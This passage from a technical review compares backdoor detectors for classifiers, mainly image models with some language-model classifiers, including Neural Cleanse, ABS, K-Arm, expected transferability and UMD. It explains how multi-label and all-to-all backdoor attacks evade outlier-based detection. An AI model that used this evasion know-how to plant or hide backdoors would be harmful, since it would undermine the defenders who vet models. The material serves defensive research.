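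Wang, Yao and colleagues then infected all 43 GTSRB labels and patched them all by unlearning. The average attack success rate fell to 2.83%, and they report similar benefits on the other models. Patching a clean label seems to do little harm. When they patched the clean labels that the outlier test had wrongly flagged in two of the face models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

This is the most useful result in the paper for a defender who expects many backdoors, because the method doesn't require most labels to be clean. But it needs a tenth of the original training set. A company that downloads a finished model may have only a few images per class, and the experiments don't show how well patching works with so little data. A defender who patches everything also doesn't learn whether anyone attacked the model, which matters when deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

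### Several triggers for one label

Inversion returns one patch per label, so a single pass found only one of the nine white squares that targeted the same GTSRB label.

Three rounds of detection and patching brought the success rates of all nine triggers below 5%. Similar tests on the other models ended with success rates below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig. Three patches can disable nine triggers only if each patch weakens several at once. That is plausible here because the squares had the same shape and colour, but unrelated triggers might take more rounds.

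In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested two triggers for one label on GTSRB and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Both *Neural Cleanse* and their own detector found only one trigger. After patching, their detector found the second trigger on GTSRB but not on ImageNet, where the images are much larger, and *Neural Cleanse* found it on neither. Repeated rounds are therefore a sensible precaution, but a round that finds nothing doesn't prove that no trigger remains.

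### When inversion itself fails

Repeated patching and patching every label both depend on recovering the attacker's trigger, and later experiments show that this recovery is less reliable than the first tests suggested. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier so that a yellow rectangle triggered the label "airplane". *Neural Cleanse* recovered something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time. Otherwise, depending on the random starting point of the search, it produced a wing-like pattern that also causes that label.

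Liu and colleagues also found that, for triggers covering 6% of the image, *Neural Cleanse* detected about 67% of the backdoored models with all 50,000 clean training images and 20% with one clean image per label.

Qiu and colleagues tested deeper networks under conditions that should have suited *Neural Cleanse*, with one infected label and a small patch covering 3.5% of the image. They trained clean and backdoored versions of four architectures, of 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which gave eight pairs of models. *Neural Cleanse* classified both models correctly in only one pair. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes a trigger harder to reconstruct from the pixels. They still judged *Neural Cleanse* the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

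The limits in the table of infected labels therefore apply to fairly small networks in which inversion works. If inversion works badly, the detector may miss an infected label even when there is only one.

### What other detectors assume

Many later detectors replace the mask size with a better measure but still compare labels, or class pairs, with one another. Of these, *TABOR*, by Guo and colleagues, is the most similar to *Neural Cleanse*. It adds penalties to the inversion to discourage patches that are very large or scattered, cover the main object, or include surplus pixels. It also replaces the mask size with a score that combines the size and smoothness of the recovered trigger with three measures of how the model responds to it.

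*TABOR* assumes the defender doesn't know how many backdoors the model contains or which labels they target. But it puts its scores through the same MAD test, so the 50% breakdown point remains. A score that separates real triggers from false ones more clearly could bring the practical limit closer to 50%, but not beyond it. *TABOR* tested at most two infected labels, out of 43 on GTSRB and 50 on ImageNet, and identified both correctly on each dataset. Less than 5% of the labels were infected, so the tests give little evidence of how the detector behaves near its limit.

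*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) explicitly assumes a single target class "for simplicity", as most related work does. Its detector, PT-RED, allows any number of source classes. For each of the K(K−1) source-target pairs among K classes, PT-RED searches for the smallest pixel change that moves most images of the source class to the target. It then takes the reciprocal of each change's size, so that suspicious pairs have large values, and fits a distribution to the values it presumes to be normal.

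The assumption of one target decides which values enter the fit. One infected label can account for at most K−1 attacked pairs, so the method leaves out the K−1 largest values and fits a gamma distribution to the rest, with a correction for having cut off the top. If G is the fitted cumulative distribution and r the largest value of all, the chance that a clean model would produce a value at least that large is

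p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K−1))

and the detector reports an attack if p is below a chosen level such as 0.05.

In a model with ten labels, the method leaves out nine of the 90 values. Two infected labels with triggers that work on every class would produce 18 attacked pairs, so at least nine of their values would remain among the 81 assumed to be normal. Those large values would make the most suspicious pair look less unusual. An all-to-all attack on the same model infects all ten labels but covers only ten pairs, one more than the method leaves out. A detector that works with class pairs can therefore tolerate some attacks that leave no clean label, even though its designers assumed a single target.

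*Neural Cleanse* can also search for a trigger for each pair of source and target labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed this for triggers that work on only some source classes and used it to find a backdoor covering one class pair on MNIST. It requires much more computation, because the number of searches grows with the square of the number of labels.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) detects infected labels without trigger inversion. For each class, the detector searches for an input that maximizes the margin between the model's score for that class and its highest score for any other class. This maximum margin tends to be unusually large for an infected label, whatever kind of trigger the attacker used. The search starts from random inputs, so the defender needs no clean images.

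In Wang, Xiang and colleagues' threat model, the basic attacker has one target class and any number of source classes. Their detector looks for a class whose margin is unusual compared with the others, so it still relies on the remaining classes as a baseline. They point out that an all-to-all attack can get past defences that assume a single target.

SCAn, the detector in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), uses the statistics of the model's internal representations to separate the ordinary images of a class from the triggered ones. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data was enough against attacks with up to eight triggers. However, SCAn can identify an infected class only if some of the images it examines carry the trigger. It therefore suits someone who holds the poisoned training set or can watch the model in use, but not a buyer who has only the finished model.

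ABS, the detector of Liu and colleagues, assumes that each target label has only one trigger, but it does not limit the number of infected labels. It also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from any class and that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. The detector raises the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that strongly increase the score of one label for every test image. It then tries to construct a trigger that excites each suspicious neuron, and reports a backdoor if the trigger makes the model assign all the clean images to the same label.

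This final check doesn't compare the label with others, so a second infected label with its own trigger and its own neuron doesn't necessarily hide the first. To choose neurons, ABS ranks each one by how much more it raises its strongest label than its second strongest, using the smallest increase over all the test images. If one trigger sends different classes to different labels, however, a neuron that responds to it may not raise any single label for every image, so ABS could pass over it.

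Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, and it detected over 90% of the backdoored ones in most settings. But its assumption about single neurons may be fragile. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS missed a backdoor with a success rate of nearly 100% when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data.

K-Arm doesn't compare labels in its final decision. The method, introduced in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), also inverts triggers, but it spends most of the computing time on the labels and class pairs whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It then compares the size of the smallest trigger with a fixed threshold, which was 300 for the models in TrojAI, a US government detection contest, and 350 for ImageNet models. Some of the contest models had more than one backdoor. Extra infected labels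 can't change a fixed threshold or make the smallest trigger look normal, so the final decision doesn't require most labels to be clean.

Two earlier steps in K-Arm are more sensitive to the number of backdoors. To save time, Shen and colleagues first discard labels that the model rarely scores highly on clean images. When searching for triggers that work on every class, they keep a label only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. Only a quarter of the labels can rank that high for any one image, so at most 0.25/0.65, or 38%, can pass. Finding one infected label is enough to reject a model, so this limit does no harm if at least one infected label passes. If every label were infected, though, the filter could still discard them all, because none might rank high often enough.

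The second step is meant to avoid false alarms. When two classes look alike, a small patch can turn either into the other, whereas a backdoor normally works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore prioritizes class pairs where the trigger is small in one direction and large in the other. If an attacker planted a backdoor in each direction, the pair would look like two similar classes, and K-Arm would spend less time searching it.

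A defender who uses a fixed threshold also has to choose its value. Shen and colleagues tested different thresholds on 40 contest models, half clean and half backdoored, and used a different value for ImageNet. *Neural Cleanse* needs no such examples because it compares each label with the others in the same model. A defender who can't assume that most labels are clean has to get a standard from other models known to be clean or backdoored, or from a property of infected labels that doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

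## Expected transferability: judging each label on its own

In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis test each label for a property that an infected label has whether or not other labels are infected, instead of comparing labels with each other. If a label is infected, a small change that makes the model assign one image to it will probably work on other images too, because the change is likely to resemble the attacker's trigger. A change found for a clean label usually works only on the image it was found for. They call their measure of this expected transferability (ET) and use the same threshold, 1/2, for every label in every model.

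Expected transferability (ET) was designed for models with two labels, such as a classifier that marks reviews as positive or negative. Outlier tests don't work on such a model, and an attacker can infect both labels by planting a trigger for each direction. ET scores and tests each label separately, so it can flag both.

### The definition

Suppose a defender wants to know whether label 1 of a two-label model f is infected. The evidence comes from clean images of class 0. A change v "flips" an image x if it makes the model give x the other label. The smallest such change, v\*(x), is the solution to

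minimise ‖v‖ subject to f(x + v) ≠ f(x)

where ‖v‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This is trigger inversion applied to a single image.

A practical search rarely finds the exact minimum, so the definition allows a margin ε. Let V(x) be the set of all changes that flip x and are at most ε larger than v\*(x). A second image y of the same class is in the transferable set T(x) if at least one change in V(x) also flips y. Expected transferability is the probability that this happens for two images X and Y drawn independently from class 0:

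ET = P(Y ∈ T(X))

For a trigger that replaces a patch of the image, the definition is the same, with the size of the mask in place of ‖v‖.

### Why the threshold is one half

For any two images of the class, there are three possibilities. Each image may have a change that flips the other, which has probability P_MT (mutual transfer). Neither may have one, which has probability P_NT (non-transfer). Otherwise, the transfer works in one direction only. Adding the probability that X's changes flip Y to the probability that Y's changes flip X counts mutual transfer twice and one-way transfer once. The two probabilities are equal because X and Y come from the same distribution, so

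2·ET = 2·P_MT + (1 − P_MT − P_NT)

and therefore

ET = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT)/2

ET is above 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than non-transfer. If 90% of pairs transfer mutually and 5% don't transfer at all, ET is 0.925. If 5% transfer mutually and 80% don't transfer at all, ET is 0.125.

Expected transferability is exactly 1/2 in a simple case. Suppose every image flips if the defender pushes it far enough in the same direction, and each image needs a push of slightly different size. For any two images, the larger push flips both and the smaller push flips only one, so transfer is one-way. Expected transferability exceeds 1/2 only if many pairs of images share a change that is nearly the smallest needed for both, such as a small trigger.

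Unlike mask size, ET is a proportion, so its scale doesn't depend on image size. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that masks for 96-by-96-pixel images were generally larger than those for 32-by-32-pixel images, for both infected and clean labels. Mask size could separate infected labels from clean ones within a dataset, but no single cut-off worked for all the datasets. They had the same problem with the size of pixel changes and with a measure of similarity between internal representations, which also varied with the network's architecture and the number of classes.

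### What is proved and what is observed

The identity for ET holds for every model, backdoored or not. It restates the threshold as a condition on P_MT and P_NT but doesn't show that infected and clean labels fall on different sides of the threshold.

For an infected label, ET is guaranteed to be exactly 1 if the trigger flips every image of the class and is no larger than ε. The trigger then belongs to V(x) for every image x, so any two images share it. The proof would also work for a larger trigger that is within ε of the smallest change for each image.

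A similar argument covers triggers that sometimes fail. Suppose the trigger is a near-smallest change for a fraction *a* of the images. Two random images both fall in that fraction with probability *a*², and when they do, the trigger transfers between them. ET is therefore at least *a*², which exceeds 1/2 when *a* is above about 71%.

By a second theorem, P_MT falls to zero as ε does, except in contrived cases where many images are equally far from the model's decision boundary. Two images can share a near-smallest change only if their smallest changes differ in size by no more than ε, which becomes less likely as ε shrinks. When P_MT is zero, ET can't exceed 1/2, so a clean label passes.

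But this theorem applies to infected labels too. A perfect search would find the exact fraction of the trigger that each image needs, and transfer would be one-way, as in the example of the pushes. The test therefore depends on searches that overshoot by enough for images to share the trigger, but not by so much that they share much else. No theorem shows that a given search method does this.

For clean labels at a realistic ε, the threshold depends on an empirical regularity that the paper calls Property 3.1, which is that more than half of all pairs are likely to show no transfer in either direction. If so, P_MT and ET must both be below 1/2. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis checked this on one clean model from each of six datasets. For 50 pairs of images per model, they compared the smallest change that flipped both images with the larger of the two changes that flipped them separately. The shared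 change was larger for most pairs, which suggests that neither image's own change would have flipped the other. A smaller check with patches, on ten pairs from each of four models, gave the same result.

*TOP* (2021) had already reported that small changes designed to fool a model transferred from image to image more readily in poisoned models than in clean ones, for a variety of models and triggers. This finding supports the idea behind ET, though not the value of 1/2.

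The limit of 1/2 can be proved for a simplified clean model in which the two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces and each input is assigned to the nearer one. The smallest change that flips an image c also flips another image c′ of its class only if c′ lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to c. Two different images can't each lie inside the other's ball, so P_MT is zero and ET is at most 1/2 for any distribution of images. Real networks have much more complicated boundaries, so this result makes the threshold plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

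### The procedure

The main experiments used 20 clean images per class. To test one label, the detector works through the images of the other class:

1. It takes one image and, from a random starting point, searches for the smallest change that flips it.
2. It applies that change to the 19 other images and records which ones flip.
3. It repeats the search from new starting points until four searches in a row add no image to the record.
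4. It calculates the share of the 19 images that flipped at least once.

ET is the average of these shares over the 20 images, and the detector flags the label if the average is above 1/2. The detector repeats the search because an image counts as transferable if any near-smallest change flips it, and each search finds only one such change. In the infected models that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis examined closely, most images reached a share of 1 within a few searches.

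In a model with more than two labels, the detector tests each label on the pooled images of all other classes. It searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign one of these images to the label, then measures the fraction of the remaining images that the model also assigns to that label after the same change. The threshold is still 1/2.

The procedure can use any trigger inversion method. The experiments used the search from PT-RED for faint changes to pixel values and the search from *Neural Cleanse* for patches. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger can run both.

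### Results with two labels

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis built two-label tasks from six image datasets. They used all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and 20 tasks from each of the other datasets, some of which combined several original classes into one. In some sets of models they infected both labels, each with its own trigger, and in others they infected only one. They counted a detection only if the test found every infected label.

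| Dataset | Detected, pixel-change triggers | Detected, patch triggers | Clean models passed, pixel-change search | Clean models passed, patch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45/45 (both infected) | 45/45 (both infected) | 45/45 | 39/45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18/20 (both infected) | 20/20 (both infected) | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| STL-10 | 16/20 (both infected) | 19/20 (one infected) | 20/20 | 20/20 |
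| TinyImageNet | 17/20 (one infected) | 19/20 (both infected) | 20/20 | 16/20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20/20 (one infected) | not tested | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| MNIST | 20/20 (one infected) | not tested | 20/20 | 19/20 |

The method detected backdoors at similar rates in models with both labels infected (163 of 170) and models with one infected label (76 of 80). The models with both labels infected are the most direct test of the method's central claim, because they have no clean label.

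All the false alarms came from the patch search, which flagged 14 of the 145 clean models. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis suspect the search found natural features of a class that were small enough to fit into a patch. In the misses they describe, the search recovered a pattern that looked nothing like the attacker's trigger, so the infected label behaved like a clean one.

The test needs little data. On CIFAR-10 with pixel-change triggers, it still caught about 80% of the attacks with two clean images per class, and it falsely flagged fewer than 10% of clean models. On MNIST, it separated infected from clean labels well using images synthesised from the suspect model itself, though it missed one infected label. It also caught all ten attacks in a set where the attacker had poisoned only correctly labelled images, and it raised no false alarms.

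### More labels and more attacks

The main experiment for models with more than two labels covered three datasets, with one model for each number of attacks. Each attack had its own target label and pixel-change trigger. The table shows the highest ET of any label in each model.

| Dataset | 1 attack | 2 attacks | 3 attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
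| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 (10 labels) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The threshold separates all nine backdoored models from the three clean ones, and extra attacks don't push the highest value down towards it. But the highest value shows only that the test found at least one infected label in each backdoored model, which is enough to reject a model but not to repair it label by label. Three attacks also infect only 30% of the labels in a ten-label model and 3% in a 100-label model.

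A second experiment compared ET with outlier tests on ten tasks, each with five CIFAR-10 classes. All three detectors had three clean images per class and used the same kind of search.

| Detector | 1 attack detected | 2 attacks detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| PT-RED | 10/10 | 0/10 | 9/10 |
| PT-RED with the MAD test | 6/10 | 2/10 | 7/10 |

Both outlier tests failed on most of these models, even though only two of the five labels were infected. PT-RED leaves out the four largest of its 20 values before estimating what is normal, but two attacks on five labels can produce eight abnormal values. The MAD test has only five values, two of which come from infected labels. ET doesn't need to estimate what is normal, and its results were perfect in all three columns.

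### Fixed thresholds in other detectors

Fixed thresholds in other detectors have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested UNICORN, another trigger-inversion method, by calling a model clean if no label's recovered trigger worked on more than 90% of images. On clean models, this rule was right in only 52% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 46% on GTSRB. A search that allows many kinds of change can often find one that works on a clean label, so a high success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor.

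In their UMD experiments, Xiang and colleagues chose thresholds for ABS and K-Arm that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on clean models. A threshold set on reference models may not work for models trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a score based on how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. The threshold was the highest score among a group of clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

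*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that act as classifiers. Its detector looks for a short phrase that moves texts from the other classes to the label under test. It then measures the average margin, which is the probability of that label minus the probability of the correct one. When there are fewer than five labels, it reports a backdoor if the average margin exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.9.

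Ordinary words can produce large margins even in a clean model. For example, adding "masterpiece" to a bad review makes it look more positive. The search therefore penalises phrases that shift the model's internal representation towards that of typical target-class texts. Li and colleagues set the weight of this penalty without reference models by copying the suspect model and planting known backdoors in some of the copies.

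They tested this on film reviews with two labels. Without the penalty, the detector flagged all ten clean models. With it, the version that searches over actual words flagged none of them and found at least nine of the ten backdoored models in each of eight settings. But it missed all ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty steers the search away from such words. That attack was less precise, since other positive words also triggered it, with a median success rate of 42%. Each attack had one target label, so the experiments don't cover models with both labels infected. With five or more labels, the detector goes back to comparing labels with one another.

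ET's threshold is better justified than these because it follows from an identity and a regularity that a defender can check. It did not require tuning on the tested models.

### Where the test can fail

A clean model with more labels has more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model's two labels raise false alarms independently, the 14 false alarms in 145 models imply a rate of about 5% per label. At that rate, 40% of clean models with ten labels would have at least one false alarm. The true figure could be much lower, because a patch would have to work on images from nine classes pooled together instead of from one. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used only pixel-change triggers in their tests with more than two labels, so they didn't measure this figure for patches.

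Computing time also grows, in the worst case with the cube of the number of labels, because there are more labels to test, more images to search from and more images that each search might add to the record. In practice, the searches stop much earlier, and a defender can use a small sample of the pooled images. The largest model in the experiments had 100 labels.

Large triggers may be harder to detect with ET than with *Neural Cleanse*, because ET needs the trigger to be close to the smallest change that flips a single image, which is usually a stricter requirement. If a smaller natural change flips the image, the search may find that change and miss the trigger. An attacker could also vary the trigger from image to image, so that the pattern recovered from one image does nothing to another.

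The attacks in the original experiments were fairly easy targets for inversion. In the two-label tasks, poisoned images made up between 9% and 29% of the target class's training set, and every trigger worked at least 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues later tested PT-RED and *Neural Cleanse*, which supplied ET's two search methods, on attacks that used as little poisoned data as possible. Four of these attacks on CIFAR-10 warped the image, reduced its colour depth, tailored the trigger to each image or poisoned only correctly labelled images. Against these four, *Neural Cleanse* identified the infected label in at most 44% of trials, and PT-RED in at most 46%. Both detectors also use outlier tests, so failed inversion may not be the only cause of the misses, but ET can't detect a trigger that its search doesn't recover.

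Yang et al., Li et al. and Xiang et al. all left ET out of their comparisons, although each group includes at least one of ET's inventors. Their results therefore don't show how ET performs against weaker attacks or when more labels are infected.

Pooling classes also weakens the detector when a trigger works on only some of them. In a ten-label model, the detector tests each label on images from the nine other classes. A trigger that works perfectly on seven of the nine gives an ET of at least (7/9)², or 0.60. If it works on only six, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.44, below the threshold.

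Triggers tend to affect classes they were not meant for, which may help the defender when the attacker is careless. On GTSRB, Yang and colleagues planted a patch meant to redirect seven classes, and it also redirected 99% of triggered images from the other classes. They reduced this to 7% by adding triggered images of those other classes, with their correct labels, to the training data. After that, the trigger worked reliably on only about a sixth of the images that ET would pool.

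An all-to-all attack is even harder to detect with ET, because its trigger sends only one source class to each label. When the detector tests a label in a ten-label model, two randomly chosen images both come from that class in only about 1 of 81 draws, so the trigger adds almost nothing to the label's ET.

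## One trigger, many target labels: all-to-all attacks and the UMD detector

An all-to-all attack can infect every label and still be nearly undetectable to a search that pools the source classes. Xiang and colleagues designed UMD (unsupervised model detection) for this attack and a wider family it belongs to. "Unsupervised" means that the defender needs no other models, clean or backdoored, to set the threshold.

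### The X2X family

Xiang and colleagues call the family X2X attacks. One trigger redirects any number of source classes, each to an assigned target label, and several source classes may share a target. Each attack corresponds to a list of source-target pairs in which no source class appears twice. A one-to-one attack has one pair, and an all-to-one attack pairs every non-target class with the same target. An all-to-all attack has K pairs with K different targets.

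The all-to-X attacks of Wang, Tian and colleagues also belong to the family, but their trigger must affect every class. In the family as a whole, an attacker can leave each of a model's K classes alone or send it to any of the K−1 other labels, so there are K^K − 1 possible attacks, or almost ten billion for ten classes.

*Neural Cleanse* also pools the source classes when it searches for a trigger. In a ten-class model with an all-to-all backdoor, the attacker's trigger sends only one of the other nine classes to the label being tested. The search therefore needs a patch large enough to override the features of the remaining eight, as it would for a clean label.

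On CIFAR-10, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that when a backdoor had one target label, the trigger recovered for that label was much smaller than the others. With two or more target labels, the sizes were similar across all ten labels, and *Neural Cleanse* usually classified the model as clean. An all-to-all backdoor planted at a poisoning rate of 0.6% still worked on 68% of triggered images after the defender applied *Neural Cleanse* and its repair method.

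These attacks also weaken defences that don't compare labels. Because the model has to recognise the source class as well as the trigger, it processes a triggered image much as it would a clean one. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested a defence that looks for inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the defender amplifies some of the model's parameters. The predictions for triggered images stayed the same only when the attack had a single target.

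They tested this defence against attacks with one shared trigger and attacks with a separate trigger for each label, then tried to remove the backdoor using the images the defence had flagged. After removal, the attack success rate with separate triggers was below 40% for two, five, eight and ten targets, but with one shared trigger it rose from 5.9% for two targets to 72.5% for ten. Infecting many labels therefore does not defeat this defence unless the attacker also makes the target depend on the source class.

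### How UMD finds the pairs

UMD searches for triggers one class pair at a time and then looks for pairs that seem to share a trigger. It has five steps:

1. Invert a trigger for every class pair. For a pair (s, t), this means finding a small change that sends most clean images of class s to label t. A ten-class model needs 90 searches.
2. Measure how well each recovered trigger transfers to the other pairs.
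3. Select a cluster of pairs whose triggers transfer to one another, with no source class appearing twice.
4. Estimate the normal size and spread of recovered triggers from the pairs outside the cluster.
5. Combine the trigger sizes in the cluster into one value, and report a backdoor if that value is abnormally small by comparison. The threshold for "abnormal" rises with the number of pairs.

Let δ be the trigger recovered for the pair (s, t). Its transferability to another pair (s′, t′) is

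TR = P(f(δ(X)) = t′)

where X is a random clean image of class s′, δ(X) is that image with the trigger added, and f is the model. Expected transferability, the statistic for judging each label on its own, measures transfer between images, whereas this one measures transfer between class pairs.

Suppose an attacker has backdoored a CIFAR-10 model so that one white square makes it classify airplanes as automobiles and ships as trucks. The search for the pair (airplane, automobile) should find a pattern close to the square. If the defender adds that pattern to pictures of ships, the model classifies them as trucks, so transferability to the pair (ship, truck) is high, as it is in the other direction. For a clean pair such as (cat, dog), the search has to find some dog-like feature, and there is no reason to expect that feature to make the model classify ships as trucks.

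The dog-like feature might make the model classify horses as dogs, though. Xiang and colleagues warn that a trigger inverted for one clean pair often works for another with the same target, especially if the defender inverts triggers on many images, because the search then tends to find general features of the target class. UMD worked better with fewer images, provided there was more than one.

The UMD paper suggests a way to choose the number of images. With K classes, a single trigger covers at most K class pairs, so a genuine cluster can account for at most K(K−1) high values among the ordered comparisons between pairs. If more than twice that many values are high, the defender halves the number of images and starts again. For ten classes, the limit is 180 high values out of 8,010 comparisons.

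The clustering step has as many possible solutions as there are possible X2X attacks, so checking them all is impractical. UMD instead starts with a candidate cluster and improves it. This can end at a local optimum, so Xiang and colleagues ran it from five starting points and kept the best result.

The clustering always selects at least two pairs, even in a clean model, so finding a cluster doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. UMD decides by comparing the cluster's trigger sizes with normal ones. It leaves the cluster out of its estimate of normal sizes so that a suspected backdoor can't shift that estimate. Such shifts weaken *Neural Cleanse* as the number of infected labels increases.

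The threshold has to rise because a larger set of clean values is more likely to contain an extreme one. If the sizes for 90 clean pairs were independent and normally distributed, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was more than two standard deviations below the average. Removing the pairs of an all-to-all attack leaves 80 clean pairs in a model with ten labels and 1,763 in a model with 43. Under the same assumptions, keeping the chance of a false alarm from the most extreme value at 5% would require a threshold of about 3.2 standard deviations for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger.

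Much of UMD's accuracy comes from its clustering, and adjusting the threshold alone is not enough. Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with two simplified versions on 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and ten clean ones. One ignored transferability and applied an outlier test to the trigger sizes of all pairs; it flagged all 50 models. The other used transferability without clustering and flagged six of the ten clean models. Changing the confidence level did not solve the false-alarm problem in these versions. The full method flagged 38 of the backdoored models and one clean model.

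### Results on 280 backdoored classifiers

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs), and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On each dataset, Xiang and colleagues tested an all-to-one attack, an all-to-all attack and three attacks of intermediate size. In a "5to5" attack, for example, the trigger sends five source classes to five target labels. They chose the class pairs at random, even for the all-to-all attacks, instead of moving every class to the next label.

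For each attack, they trained ten classifiers with a faint change to pixel values as the trigger and ten with a patch. They excluded the patch versions of the two largest attacks on Imagenette because most of those attacks failed, leaving 280 backdoored classifiers. The attacker poisoned 300 images per source class on CIFAR-10, 70 on GTSRB and 200 on Imagenette. An all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 therefore used 3,000 poisoned images, or 6% of the original training set. All the attacks they kept succeeded on more than 78% of triggered images, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images.

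UMD ran PT-RED's inversion method with ten clean images per class and *Neural Cleanse*'s with 20, and flagged a model if either run found a backdoor. The five detectors compared with UMD were *Neural Cleanse*, ABS, PT-RED, K-Arm and MNTD, which trains a second classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. ABS, K-Arm and MNTD need example models to set their thresholds, so Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds that detected the most attacks at an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

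The table shows the share of models that each detector classified correctly. For clean models, that is the share it did not flag.

| Dataset and attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | PT-RED | MNTD | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.60 | set | 0.70 | set | set | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2to2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
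| CIFAR-10, 5to5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8to8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB, clean | 0.90 | set | 0.20 | set | set | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB, 20to20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| GTSRB, 30to30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
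| GTSRB, 40to40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, all-to-all | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Imagenette, clean | 0.90 | set | 0.80 | set | set | 0.80 |
| Imagenette, all-to-one | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Imagenette, 3to3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Imagenette, 5to5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Imagenette, 8to8 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
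| Imagenette, all-to-all | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

("Set" marks the three detectors whose false-alarm rate Xiang and colleagues fixed in advance.)

On Imagenette, *Neural Cleanse* detected 85% of all-to-one attacks but only 15% of all-to-all attacks, while UMD detected 90% and 100%. Part of the fall could be due to the type of trigger, because *Neural Cleanse* searches for patches and the all-to-all models on Imagenette had only pixel-change triggers. But it caught 17 of the 20 all-to-one models, so it must have found at least seven of the ten with pixel-change triggers. The number of targets therefore explains most of the difference. (The 15% is odd, since the design leaves only ten models in that group.)

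On CIFAR-10, *Neural Cleanse* flagged 40% of the clean models but only 20% to 30% of those with several infected labels, so an alarm there is no evidence of a multi-target attack. PT-RED also flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones on GTSRB, at 80% against an average of 51%. Its outlier test allows for almost all the class pairs in an all-to-all attack, and it caught nearly as many of these attacks as all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but none on Imagenette.

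K-Arm came closest to UMD on all three datasets. Averaged over the five attacks, it detected 74% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 (compared with 91% for UMD), 87% on GTSRB (91%) and 77% on Imagenette (85%). But K-Arm did better than UMD against all-to-one attacks on two of the datasets.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that K-Arm does well because it can recover the trigger for a single class pair, and an X2X attack is a set of one-to-one attacks that share a trigger. For a model with N classes, Shen and colleagues' design of K-Arm includes N possible searches that pool the source classes and N(N−1) for individual class pairs. K-Arm also had an advantage over UMD in this comparison, because Xiang and colleagues set its threshold using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

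UMD raised false alarms on 10% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 20% on Imagenette, although its target was 5%. CIFAR-10 had only ten clean models, so its 10% is a single false alarm.

UMD also identifies the backdoored class pairs, which helps a defender who wants to repair the model. In the all-to-all attacks it detected, it found an average of 98% of these pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on GTSRB and 65% on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low figure on Imagenette to clean pairs that naturally behave like backdoored ones.

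They then repaired the detected CIFAR-10 models with the unlearning method from *Neural Cleanse*, but added each recovered trigger only to images of its source class. The success rate of all-to-all attacks fell from 89.9% to 11.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. For 2to2 and 5to5 attacks, the success rate fell to 1.4%. Unlearning can therefore work against all-to-all backdoors if the defender inverts the triggers for individual class pairs.

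### The clean majority among class pairs

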